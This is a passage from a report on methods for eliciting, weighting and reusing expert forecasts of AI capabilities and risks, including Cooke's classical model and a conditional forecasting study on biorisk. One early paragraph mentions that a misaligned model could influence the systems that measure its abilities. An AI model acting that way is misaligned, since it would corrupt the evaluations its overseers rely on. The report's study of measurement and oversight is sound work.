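The company had since become less confident. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to automate research was accelerating. A news item on the brokerage site Webull adds that the August risk report rated the risk from automated research as low, up from very low in February's. Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points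 out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not.

A developer could also replace the surveys with an index that measures how much of its research is led by models under human supervision. The models themselves would rate each project for the index.

An index like this could track changes from month to month, and it wouldn't depend on how a few employees interpret a forecasting question. But it would measure the share of the work that models lead, while Anthropic's revised threshold concerns the speed of progress. If the models led a quarter of the work and did it instantly, while the rest took as long as before, the work would go 1/(1 − 0.25), or about 1.33, times as fast. Under the same assumptions, the share would have to reach 50% to double the pace. The true effect could be larger, because the models could also speed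 up work that people lead.

Such ratings would again raise the problem of shared errors, because a model that tends to give AI too much credit will repeat that mistake across thousands of projects. A more serious concern is that a misaligned model, meaning one with goals its developers didn't intend, could influence the systems that measure its abilities. Anthropic warned of this in the Opus 4.6 system card, though it thought the risk small for Opus 4.6.

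The developer could check the index by asking people to rate a random sample of the same work without seeing the models' ratings. Some of the raters should come from outside the company. Employees would still be useful because they know who had the idea for a project and who rescued it, and because they would be judging finished work.

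## Testing experts on questions with known answers

When a panel splits into two groups, as the panel in the Cybench pilot did, organisers can't tell from the answers alone which group deserves more trust. Track records would help, but few AI specialists have them. Organisers can build a short track record for each expert during the study by adding seed questions, whose answers they already know or will soon learn.

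For example, 48 experts on a food-poisoning panel at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention answered 14 seed questions. In one, the organisers told them that inspectors had tested 11,277 samples of raw ground beef for salmonella in 2016 and asked how many were positive. The answer was 200. Hardly anyone would know that figure by heart, but someone who understood the subject could give a sensible range.

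### How Cooke's classical model sets weights

Roger Cooke's classical model is probably the most widely used way to turn such answers into weights. For each question, an expert gives three figures that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. Her figures create four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. If she is well calibrated, the true values will fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions.

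Cooke, in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, measures the mismatch as follows:

*T* = 2*N* × Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

*N* is the number of seed questions, *p* is the probability the expert gave to an interval, and *s* is the share of true values that fell in that interval. The sum covers all four intervals, and an interval with no true values adds zero. *T* is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it rises as they diverge.

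The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a *T* at least this large by chance. Analysts calculate it from the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard tool for testing whether counts differ from expected values. A score near 0 means that chance is unlikely to explain the expert's errors.

An expert could do fairly well on calibration by giving enormous ranges, so Cooke also scores how narrow they are. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's figures and the true value, and extends it by, say, 10% at each end. Write *r* for the share of this background range that an interval covers. The information score is the average, over all the questions, of:

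Σ *p* × ln(*p*/*r*)

Suppose the background range runs from 0 to 100. An expert who answers 20, 40 and 60 gets an information score of 0.56 on that question. An expert who answers 30, 40 and 50 gets 1.15, so halving the expert's range roughly doubles the score in this example.

An expert's weight is their calibration score times their information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The table shows three invented experts who each answered ten seed questions. Dora always gave ranges like the wider one above, while Fay and Emil always gave ranges like the narrower one.

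| | True values in the four intervals | Calibration | Information | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| Fay | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.78 |
| Emil | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 |

Emil's 90% ranges missed the true value six times out of ten. A cut-off of 0.05 excludes him, so the panel's answer is a weighted average of the other two experts' probability distributions, with 63% of the weight on Fay's and 37% on Dora's. Without a cut-off, Emil would still have had only about 0.2% of the weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. The information score mainly separates experts who are similarly well calibrated, so Fay gets more weight than Dora because her ranges are narrower.

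The cut-off matters more for people with decent scores. In the usual version of the model, the analyst tries different cut-offs, scores each resulting combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert, and keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product. If that cut-off were 0.7, Fay would also get no weight and Dora would get all of it. Cooke stresses that experts who get no weight have not been rejected, since the remaining experts may already cover what they had to offer. Organisers should still publish their answers and reasons, especially on a question about a capability threshold.

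Many AI panels estimate probabilities, such as the chance that an attack step succeeds, but the classical model scores ranges for quantities. Hanea and colleagues suggest asking for a frequency instead where possible. An expert would estimate how many of 1,000 similar attempts would succeed, and give a range.

### Performance weights against equal weights

On the salmonella question, performance weights gave a more accurate estimate and a narrower range than equal weights. The true figure was 200, and the average of the 48 experts' middle figures was 533. Cooke reports in the magazine Resources that averaging the experts' full distributions with equal weights gave a middle figure of 286 and a 90% range from 1 to 4,769. Performance weights gave 230, with a range from 60 to 350. But Cooke picked this question as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often the method works.

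*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that in early tests, weighting experts by their performance on seed questions, whose answers are known, beat weighting them equally in 32 of 33 studies. These tests used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge the result. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that such a test can't show whether the weights work on other questions. It adds that the tests scored results by the product of calibration and information, which the classical model is designed to raise.

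Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, dealt with the first of these objections. They used 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions, on subjects from volcanoes to air traffic control. In each study they set the weights on about 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. With ten questions, they tried all 45 ways of holding back two and averaged the results. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and their combined score was typically about 1.6 times that of equal weights.

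The advantage of performance weights over equal weights came from narrower ranges. Their average calibration score on the held-back questions was slightly worse, at 0.43 against 0.54. Performance weights therefore suit an organiser who wants a useful central estimate better than one who is checking a capability threshold.

Cooke and colleagues also measured how close the middle figures came to the truth, which neither of the model's scores directly rewards. Errors from averaging the experts' middle figures were typically 1.65 times as large as those from a version of performance weighting, and 1.46 times as large as those from equally weighted distributions. Performance weights reduced the error by only about 12% compared with equal weights. Most of the improvement came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions, which organisers can do without seed questions. The 12% may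 be too high, since this comparison apparently used the same questions to set the weights and to measure the errors.

Performance weighting also produced fewer large overestimates. Its estimate was more than three times the true value for 48 of the questions, compared with 60 for equal weights and 112 for the averaged middle figures.

### Whether the differences between experts last

Weighting makes sense only if some experts are better than others. To test this, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned the answers to each seed question among the experts on a panel, so that each shuffled "expert" had a mixture of several people's answers. They did this 1,000 times per study. If the differences between experts were only luck, the real best expert would beat 70% of the shuffled best experts in about 15 of the 49 studies, but this happened in 31. They estimate that luck could explain the differences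 in about a fifth of the panels.

The very low scores were harder to reproduce by shuffling than the very high ones. Very bad performance therefore seems more persistent than very good performance, perhaps because someone who gives ranges that are too narrow does so on question after question. Such people are common, as only 140 of the 530 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. Seed questions may be more useful for finding poor performers like Emil than for choosing between better ones like Dora and Fay.

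Choosing between Dora and Fay is difficult because luck strongly affects scores on only ten questions. If one true value had fallen below Dora's low figure instead of between her middle and high figures, her calibration score would have been 0.31 instead of 0.83. Even a perfectly calibrated expert's score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such experts had equally narrow ranges and independent calibration scores, one would get at least twice the other's weight about half the time, and at least ten times the other's weight about one time in ten.

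A study of melting ice sheets shows how unstable the weights can be. The study used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, more than most. When Cooke and colleagues left out three questions at a time, eight of the experts received some weight in at least one of the 560 versions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 100%. Cooke and colleagues accept that their results support the method in general, not any particular set of weights.

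### Seed questions that share a cause

The chi-squared calculation assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes a panel on political violence in which eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in different regions in 2016. An unexpected worldwide surge would have put all eight true values near or above the top of everyone's ranges, and the calculation would have treated an expert's failure to foresee it as eight separate errors.

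In Calleo's simulations, the usual score fell below 0.05 for up to 68% of well-calibrated experts, instead of the intended 5%. Calleo estimates that the panel's 21 questions provided about as much information as 11 independent ones, though other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 8 to 15.

All 15 experts in the analysis had calibration scores below 0.001, but the classical model gave one of them 98% of the weight. Weights only compare experts with one another, so a reader who sees them without the scores might mistake the least bad expert for a good one. Correcting for the related questions raised that expert's score to about 0.05, but the panel as a whole still looked poorly calibrated.

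Calleo also ran a simulation of eight experts, some designed to be overconfident or biased, who answered 20 seed questions and then 40 new ones. When the analyst chose the cut-off in the usual way, nearly all the weight went to one or two experts, and errors on the new questions were between 6% lower and about 1% higher than with equal weights. When the analyst left out the cut-off and weighted experts by the product of their two scores, errors were 16% to 19% lower. The simulation measured accuracy differently from the classical model's own scores, so it also avoids the charge of circularity.

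Real experts may differ from simulated ones, but the result makes sense, because choosing the cut-off on a handful of questions adds another way for luck to affect the outcome. Organisers who use performance weights would do well to try them without a cut-off and to publish the equally weighted answer alongside, so that readers can see how much the weighting changes the answer.

### What could serve as seed questions for AI

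Cooke and colleagues recommend finding good seed questions by imagining an experiment that would answer the real question if money and ethics were no obstacle. Often somebody has already done a smaller version of it without publishing the results. Suppose a panel has to estimate how many beginners in 100 would manage to grow a dangerous virus with a model's help. The ideal experiment would give beginners the model and the virus, but a practical one would use a harmless organism instead. The organisers of the practical experiment might know its results months before publication.

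Hanea and colleagues consider experiments still under way the ideal source of test questions, because nobody can look up the answers. One trial can also supply several questions, such as how many participants without AI will complete each laboratory step, how many with AI will do so and how long each group will take. Answering these questions takes the same kind of thinking as answering the real one. But there are few such trials, and if one of them recruits unusually able beginners, most of its results will come out higher than the experts expected. Ten questions from a single trial may therefore provide only as much information about the experts' judgement as a few independent ones.

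Unpublished benchmark results are much easier to get. A developer could run a model on ten tests, keep the scores secret and let the organisers ask the panel about them. Panellists who work for that developer may have seen the scores, so they would need different questions. The larger problem is again that the results share a cause. If the surprises on the ten tests had a correlation of 0.5, Calleo's formula would make the ten questions worth about three and a half independent ones. Using several models and very different kinds of test would help. Even then, the questions would test experts' knowledge of models rather than their knowledge of beginners in a laboratory.

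**Counts of incidents.** For a panel on cybercrime, organisers could ask how many ransomware attacks a named agency recorded last quarter, or what share of a company's staff clicked on a link in its latest phishing test. SaferAI's ransomware panel disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, so such questions would test its members where a test is most needed. However, companies may hide many attacks, so an expert could estimate the true number well and still miss the official count.

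Specialists are scarce, and the organisers need one to help make the seed questions relevant. That specialist can't sit on the panel because she will have seen the answers. At 20 questions a day, ten seed questions also take each expert half a day that she could have spent on the real ones.

### Whether skill would carry over

Good scores on seed questions are useful only if they predict good answers to the target questions. Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution did better than their students on technical questions, on both calibration and information. But Hanea and colleagues see no reason to believe that good performance on one type of task transfers to another. Cooke and colleagues also warn that their results might not extend to the target questions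 if experts' scores depended on something particular to the seed questions.

The habit of giving ranges of about the right width probably transfers fairly well between questions in the same format, so an expert whose 90% ranges miss six benchmark scores out of ten should probably widen her ranges for attack success too. But there is no reason to expect an understanding of how models perform on tests to extend to what criminals do with them.

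The organisers of an AI panel could check this by asking each expert to forecast a trial's results and ten unpublished benchmark scores before the trial reports. They would then see whether the experts who forecast the benchmark scores well also forecast the trial results well. A single panel would be too small. With ten experts, an observed correlation of 0.5 would be consistent with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 reliably would take about 30 experts, so several organisers would have to ask the same seed questions and pool the answers.

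Even this check is unavailable for the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe, because no trial closely resembles what is being forecast. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament also found no link between short-run accuracy and long-run beliefs.

### Asking experts to predict their peers

When a question can't be resolved for decades, organisers can ask experts to predict something that can be checked now, such as the other experts' answers. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) reports a survey that did this with 67 people in February and March 2025. The survey defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience, and counted only those that could be benefited or harmed at least roughly as much as a typical human. Participants estimated the probability that such minds would exist by 2040, then predicted the median answer of the other experts in their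 group.

| Group | People | Average prediction of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts' estimate was 18 percentage points too low, a gap that chance would rarely produce. Caviola and Saad offer several explanations. The AI experts may have thought they had special insight, or that their colleagues were too cautious. People may avoid publicly admitting that they expect digital minds soon, which would make the view seem rarer than it is. Or the survey may have attracted people who held that view, without the participants allowing for this.

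The groups' real medians ranged from 15% to 50.5%, but four of the five average predictions were between 30% and 34%. Many participants may have been picturing a typical expert instead of the people in their group. If so, the philosophers may have looked perceptive only because their real median was close to the answer they imagined a typical expert would give.

These results show that the AI experts misjudged their colleagues' opinion. This matters because some panel members may understate their concern to avoid standing out if they each believe the others are less worried. Showing everyone the first-round answers would correct that false impression. But the results can't show whether 32% or 50% is closer to the truth about digital minds, because both figures describe opinions.

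There is also little evidence that people who predict their peers well know more about the subject. Caviola and Saad compared respondents' accuracy at predicting their peers with their answers to about 50 other items. Four of the correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three, and none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. Better predictors tended to expect digital minds to multiply faster once the first one existed, but Caviola and Saad treat this as tentative. They point out that good peer forecasters may just have guessed who else was taking the survey.

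### Reciprocal scoring

In reciprocal scoring, the organisers divide forecasters into two groups that can't communicate, and pay each person according to how close her answer comes to the other group's median. They can do this as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about 2040. If a forecaster expects the other group to study the evidence carefully and report what it finds, her best strategy is to do the same.

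The method gives people a reason to work hard on questions that may never resolve, and it discourages eccentric answers given for effect. But the answers it produces depend on what each group expects the other to say. Suppose two groups of AI experts had the beliefs in the survey, where their own median is 50% but each group expects the other to say 32%. Everyone who wants the reward would answer about 32%. The groups would be paid for agreeing closely, and the organisers would report a figure 18 points below what the experts believed.

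A well-known number can have the same effect. If everyone has read a report that puts some risk at 10%, then 10% is a safe answer for people who can't talk to one another, whether or not they believe it. An expert with private evidence that the risk is higher would lose money by giving a higher number, unless she thought the other group had the same evidence. Reciprocal scoring is therefore a poor fit for panels whose main purpose is to find out what only a few specialists know. Organisers who use it should also ask for each person's own belief, without a reward, and publish both figures.

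### Coherence checks

A coherence check looks for answers that can't all be true. The probability that something happens by 2040 can't be lower than the probability that it happens by 2030, and the survey's medians were 40% and 20%. The chance that digital minds arrive before human-level AI can't be higher than the chance that they ever arrive, and the medians were 27.5% and 73%. The medians passed both tests, but medians can be consistent when individuals' answers aren't, so an organiser should check each person's answers separately.

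Softer checks can reveal an expert's assumptions even when her forecasts don't contradict each other. The survey's median probabilities for the arrival of digital minds were 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. If digital minds don't exist by 2030, these figures imply about a 2.8% chance of arrival per year over the following decade. If they don't exist by 2050, the implied chance is about 0.7% per year for the rest of the century. This is a large drop for a technology that people expect to keep improving. Some participants explained it by saying that any obstacle remaining by then would probably be a hard one. Others allowed for a catastrophe that would prevent digital minds from ever arriving. An expert who has no such explanation may want to change one of her figures.

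For a risk model, the organisers can ask an expert for the probability that each step succeeds and, separately, that the whole attack does. Suppose an attack has ten steps, and she gives each one an 80% chance of success if the earlier steps have worked. Those figures imply about an 11% chance for the whole attack. If she has put that chance at 40%, at least one of her figures is wrong. The organisers can show her the conflict, but they can't work out from the arithmetic which figure she should change. She might decide that the steps are easier than she had said, or that 40% was a guess based on attacks that made the news. An expert who had said 11% would have passed the check, even if the real chance was 1%.

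## Using forecasts that experts have already made

Organising a new panel can take months, and the few people qualified to join it may decline. Sometimes another organiser has already asked a good panel the same question and published the answers. Reusing those answers saves most of the work, but only if they fit the new question and are still up to date.

### When an old forecast can replace a new panel

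The old forecast has to be about the same quantity as the new question. For example, *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic, which might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10 in every 100 science and engineering graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. A developer worried about terrorist groups can't reuse the 1.0%, because it covers only people acting alone. Sometimes the mismatch is harder to see. titotal, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's 23% for rapid AI progress was a forecast of how the panel would vote, not the probability of rapid progress.

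The definitions have to match as well, and they can change after people have answered. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed a survey in which the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast developments in 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was a 40% chance, but OpenAI dropped the category from its safety framework in April, so nobody could score the forecast.

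An organiser also needs to know when people gave their answers, which can be long before publication. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that superforecasters gave a 1% chance and domain experts 9% on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's question about Nick Bostrom and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Both groups answered in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The individual answers, or at least their spread, matter too. In the Cybench pilot, the mean fell in a gap between two groups of answers, which someone who reused only the mean would not see. An organiser who has the individual answers can also combine them with a different formula, or later give less weight to people who forecast badly.

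Finally, nothing decisive should have happened since the forecasts were made. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) discusses a survey, published in February, on when AI would beat superforecasters on a benchmark of forecasting skill. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The February answers are now mainly useful as a record of what people expected.

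If an old forecast fails one of these checks, the organiser can still show it to a few of the original experts and ask what they would change. This is much quicker than starting again with new people.

### What the main collections contain

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is a good place to start because it covers many subjects and surveys the same people repeatedly. It had 339 experts at launch, including highly cited AI scientists, economists, technical staff at AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the experts about once a month, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and their written reasons averaged 92 words.

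The surveys have covered scientific discovery, AI at work, AI research, robotics and security. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes questions on financial losses from cybercrime, on catastrophes that kill more than 10% of the world's population, and on when a major government will restrict the release of an AI model. The next survey asked about health, life expectancy and wealth. Someone modelling the risk of AI-assisted fraud might find the cybercrime forecast useful, although cybercrime losses include losses from crimes that didn't involve AI.

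On many questions, each expert gives a middle figure, a lower figure with a 25% chance that the truth lies below it, and an upper figure with a 25% chance that the truth lies above it. Murphy and colleagues used these figures to separate disagreement between experts, which accounted for 51% of the total variation, from each expert's own uncertainty, which accounted for the other 49%. A range based only on the differences between the experts' middle figures would be about 30% too narrow.

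The organiser should also check what background figures the experts saw. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The survey gave the current figure as 2%, but a later version of the same source put it at about 4%. An expert who reached 18% by expecting a ninefold increase would have answered about 37% if she had started from the later figure, while one who thought directly about work in 2030 might still have said 18%. An expert's written reasons may show which method she used.

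AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers several times about when machines will outperform people. The median date was 2061 in a survey published in 2018 and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) compares the two and leaves open whether the researchers had learned from recent progress or were following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The 2047 date fits that habit, but the 2061 date was more than 40 years away. Some of the shift may also come from changes in the group surveyed, because AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published recently.

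Metaculus is a public website where people post forecasts and can revise them at any time, so its forecasts can be much more recent than those of a yearly survey. However, 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises the definition in Metaculus's AGI question as too strict, because it requires robotic abilities that an AI wouldn't need for office work, and too loose, because it doesn't require an AI to carry out long projects or have new scientific ideas. 80,000 Hours also thinks the participants are unusually interested in AI.

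Forecasts of "human-level AI" can vary a lot depending on how the term is defined and who is asked. The table also includes the AI Digest survey and the panel's latest dates, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Who answered | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
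| AI Digest's respondents | The same | 2030 |
| Experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at mainly non-physical work, for at most five times the cost | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |

The first two groups forecast the same event, but their dates are 17 years apart. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, and three-quarters of its respondents saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. They also answered later than the researchers, which may explain part of the gap.

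The 2050 date is easy to misquote because it assumes that the event happens before 2100. The median expert gave an 80% chance of that. If it does happen by then, the chance is 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. If one person had given all these figures, she would put the overall chance by 2050 at only 40%, and it wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, nearly five years ahead of the median forecast.

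The size of the error is less certain than it looks. A reader commenting on the institute's article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved three between them, and GPT-5.2 added two to that total. A model with a 14% chance of solving each problem would solve five or more about 5% of the time. The question also asked for the best score by any model, and the best of several scores is more likely to be high by chance than a single score.

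Forecasts also varied widely around the median. The most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of at least 60% by 2030. The institute hopes to identify the people who do best on questions like this one and look at what they believe about other subjects.

AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark results more accurately, at least over a single year. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results Epoch AI recorded.

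| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a score of 1 matches human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
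| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the respondents were mostly right about benchmarks and less reliable about effects in the wider world. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the recorded result was 66.3%, but correcting that result doubled the forecast's error. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that with the right figure, respondents who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion, which is still far too low.

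The respondents also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks they underestimated how much models could help people without expert knowledge. A single event that happened after being given a 30% chance is weak evidence of poor forecasting, and the rating is a company's judgement, not a measurement of how much models help such people.

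Most of these benchmark forecasts were too low, as were those in the 2022 tournament, so an organiser who reuses a benchmark forecast should take the upper part of the experts' range seriously. Raising every AI forecast by a fixed amount would be a mistake, because AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores and public concern. We also can't infer from errors about test scores whether experts overestimate or underestimate the harm that models will cause.

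### How quickly a forecast ages

An AI model's 80% time horizon is the length of software task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The longest on record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3.

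On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Eighteen days after the survey opened, models had already made 84% of the progress that the median expert expected by the end of December. Some panellists may have answered after seeing the result, and we can't tell from the median how many did.

The median forecast could still turn out to be right if progress slowed sharply. But it is only 18 minutes longer than a published result, so anyone planning for December would learn little from it. One way to update it is to apply the growth rate the experts expected to the new starting point. Growth from 1.5 hours on 20 April to 3.4 hours at the end of the year means doubling about every seven months. At that rate, 3.1 hours on 8 May would become about 6.6 hours by the end of December.

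This updated figure is only a rough guide, because progress comes in jumps as new models are released. The experts may have expected one large jump in 2026 that came early. The organiser could show a few panellists both 3.4 and 6.6 hours and ask which is now closer to their view.

The panel's longer forecasts imply that progress will slow. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would reach an 80% time horizon of 8 hours by 2030. The experts' medians imply that going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours would take eight months, while going from 3.4 to 8 hours, about the same proportional increase, would take three or four years. The superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Experts may have good reasons to expect progress to slow, but an organiser should look for those reasons before using the 2030 date.

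Broader opinions changed much more slowly. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the institute asked panellists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with credit cards at level 7 and electricity at level 8. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose only from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. An organiser who wanted experts' views on AI's general importance could have used a nine-month-old survey and got roughly the same answer. The answers could still be inaccurate, and nobody can score them before 2040.

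A forecast's age is a poor guide to whether it is still usable. When organisers publish a forecast, they could also ask the experts which results would make them change it. Later readers could then check for those results before using the forecast.

### The 2025 biorisk study

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if a stated event, such as a particular test result, occurs. It can stay useful longer than an ordinary forecast because the experts have thought about the new evidence before it arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes the clearest example so far.

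The institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Twenty-seven of the experts reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one of the two. The experts included staff of leading molecular biology laboratories and researchers at think tanks. The institute invited the generalists for their results in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

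All the participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI models had reached particular abilities by early 2026. In one scenario, an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well someone can work out what went wrong in a virology experiment.

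The participants also considered what safeguards could achieve, assuming that AI had enabled a given share of non-experts to make live influenza virus. The safeguards combined protections against misuse of the models with a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Developers would also have to keep their most advanced models closed, so that nobody could download one and remove its protections.

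| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with the safeguards in place | 0.4% |

The generalists gave similar estimates. Both groups expected AI to take years to reach these abilities, and the median respondent thought no model would match the top virology team until after 2030. The study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, explains that these forecasts prompted the researchers to find out how well virologists and current models did on the test. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, they found that OpenAI's o3 had already matched the top virologists by April 2025.

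### How a test result selects the forecast

The study's main risk estimate was 0.3% before the test result. Once o3 had matched the virologists, the 1.5% estimate applied instead. A developer didn't have to convene another panel, because the experts had already estimated the risk in this situation.

The change follows from how the two estimates are related. Write *E* for the epidemic and *R* for the test result. For any one expert:

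*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* if *R*) × *P*(*R*) + *P*(*E* if not *R*) × (1 − *P*(*R*))

Suppose one expert gave both median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if a model matched the virologists. She must have thought this result was at most 20% likely by early 2026, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Her low overall estimate depended on the result being unlikely. Once it has happened, her estimate becomes 1.5%, and anyone still quoting the 0.3% is relying on an assumption that turned out to be false.

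The match with the scenario is close but not exact. The experts imagined a model reaching this level in early 2026, and o3 did so about a year earlier. The earlier date gave criminals more time to learn to use such models before 2028, but also gave governments and companies more time to respond.

Only the drop in risk from 1.25% without safeguards to 0.4% with them compares the same scenario, in which half of non-experts can make influenza virus with AI's help. The 1.5% figure comes from a different scenario, so the gap between 1.5% and 0.4% doesn't measure the effect of safeguards. A score on a written test doesn't establish that half of non-experts can make the virus.

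In a pilot survey, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute also collected conditional forecasts from 8 experts and 10 superforecasters. The participants predicted how much AI progress would speed up, and how society would be affected, if models achieved several hypothetical test results. With so few participants, the reasons for their disagreements are probably more useful than the median forecasts.

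### If the experts misjudged the test

Experts who misjudge when a result will arrive may still be right about what it means. For example, a virologist could underestimate the speed of AI progress but correctly judge how much an AI with her skills would help a terrorist. So the fact that the result came earlier than experts expected doesn't, by itself, discredit their 1.5% forecast.

However, if a model passes the test much earlier than the experts forecast, that does give some reason to doubt the test. The experts may have expected a pass to take longer because they thought it required practical laboratory skill. The test may be easier than they thought, or may depend more on written knowledge.

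Suppose an expert thinks there is an 80% chance that the test measures practical skill and a 20% chance that it measures only written knowledge. If a model passes, she thinks the yearly risk would rise to 1.8% in the first case and stay at 0.3% in the second, so her average estimate is 1.5%. She also thinks a model has a 5% chance of passing early if the test requires practical skill and a 30% chance if it doesn't. An early pass would therefore lower her probability that the test measures practical skill from 80% to 40%, and her estimate of the risk from 1.5% to 0.9%.

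The question specified early 2026, so a very careful expert would have considered what a pass that early would show about the test. But an expert could easily picture a model with a virologist's abilities and forget to consider this.

Some experts in the study may have overestimated what the test shows. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.5% if a model matched virologists on the test, but only 1.25% if AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. One might expect the second estimate to be higher, because it assumes a real-world ability for which the test is only indirect evidence. The experts may have had a good reason, such as believing that a model with expert knowledge would also help trained scientists make something worse than influenza. The difference is also small enough to be random. Even so, an organiser should ask the experts about it before basing a decision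 on the 1.5%.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead people about causes. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of asking whether the economy will decline if the Democrats win an election. A forecaster might say yes because bad economic news helps the Democrats win, even if she thinks their policies would do no harm. Similarly, governments may be more likely to require screening of orders for genetic material after a frightening incident. An expert who expects this would give a higher risk for a world with screening, which would make screening look less effective than it is. Organisers can prevent this by asking experts to imagine two worlds that are identical until the day one of them introduces screening.

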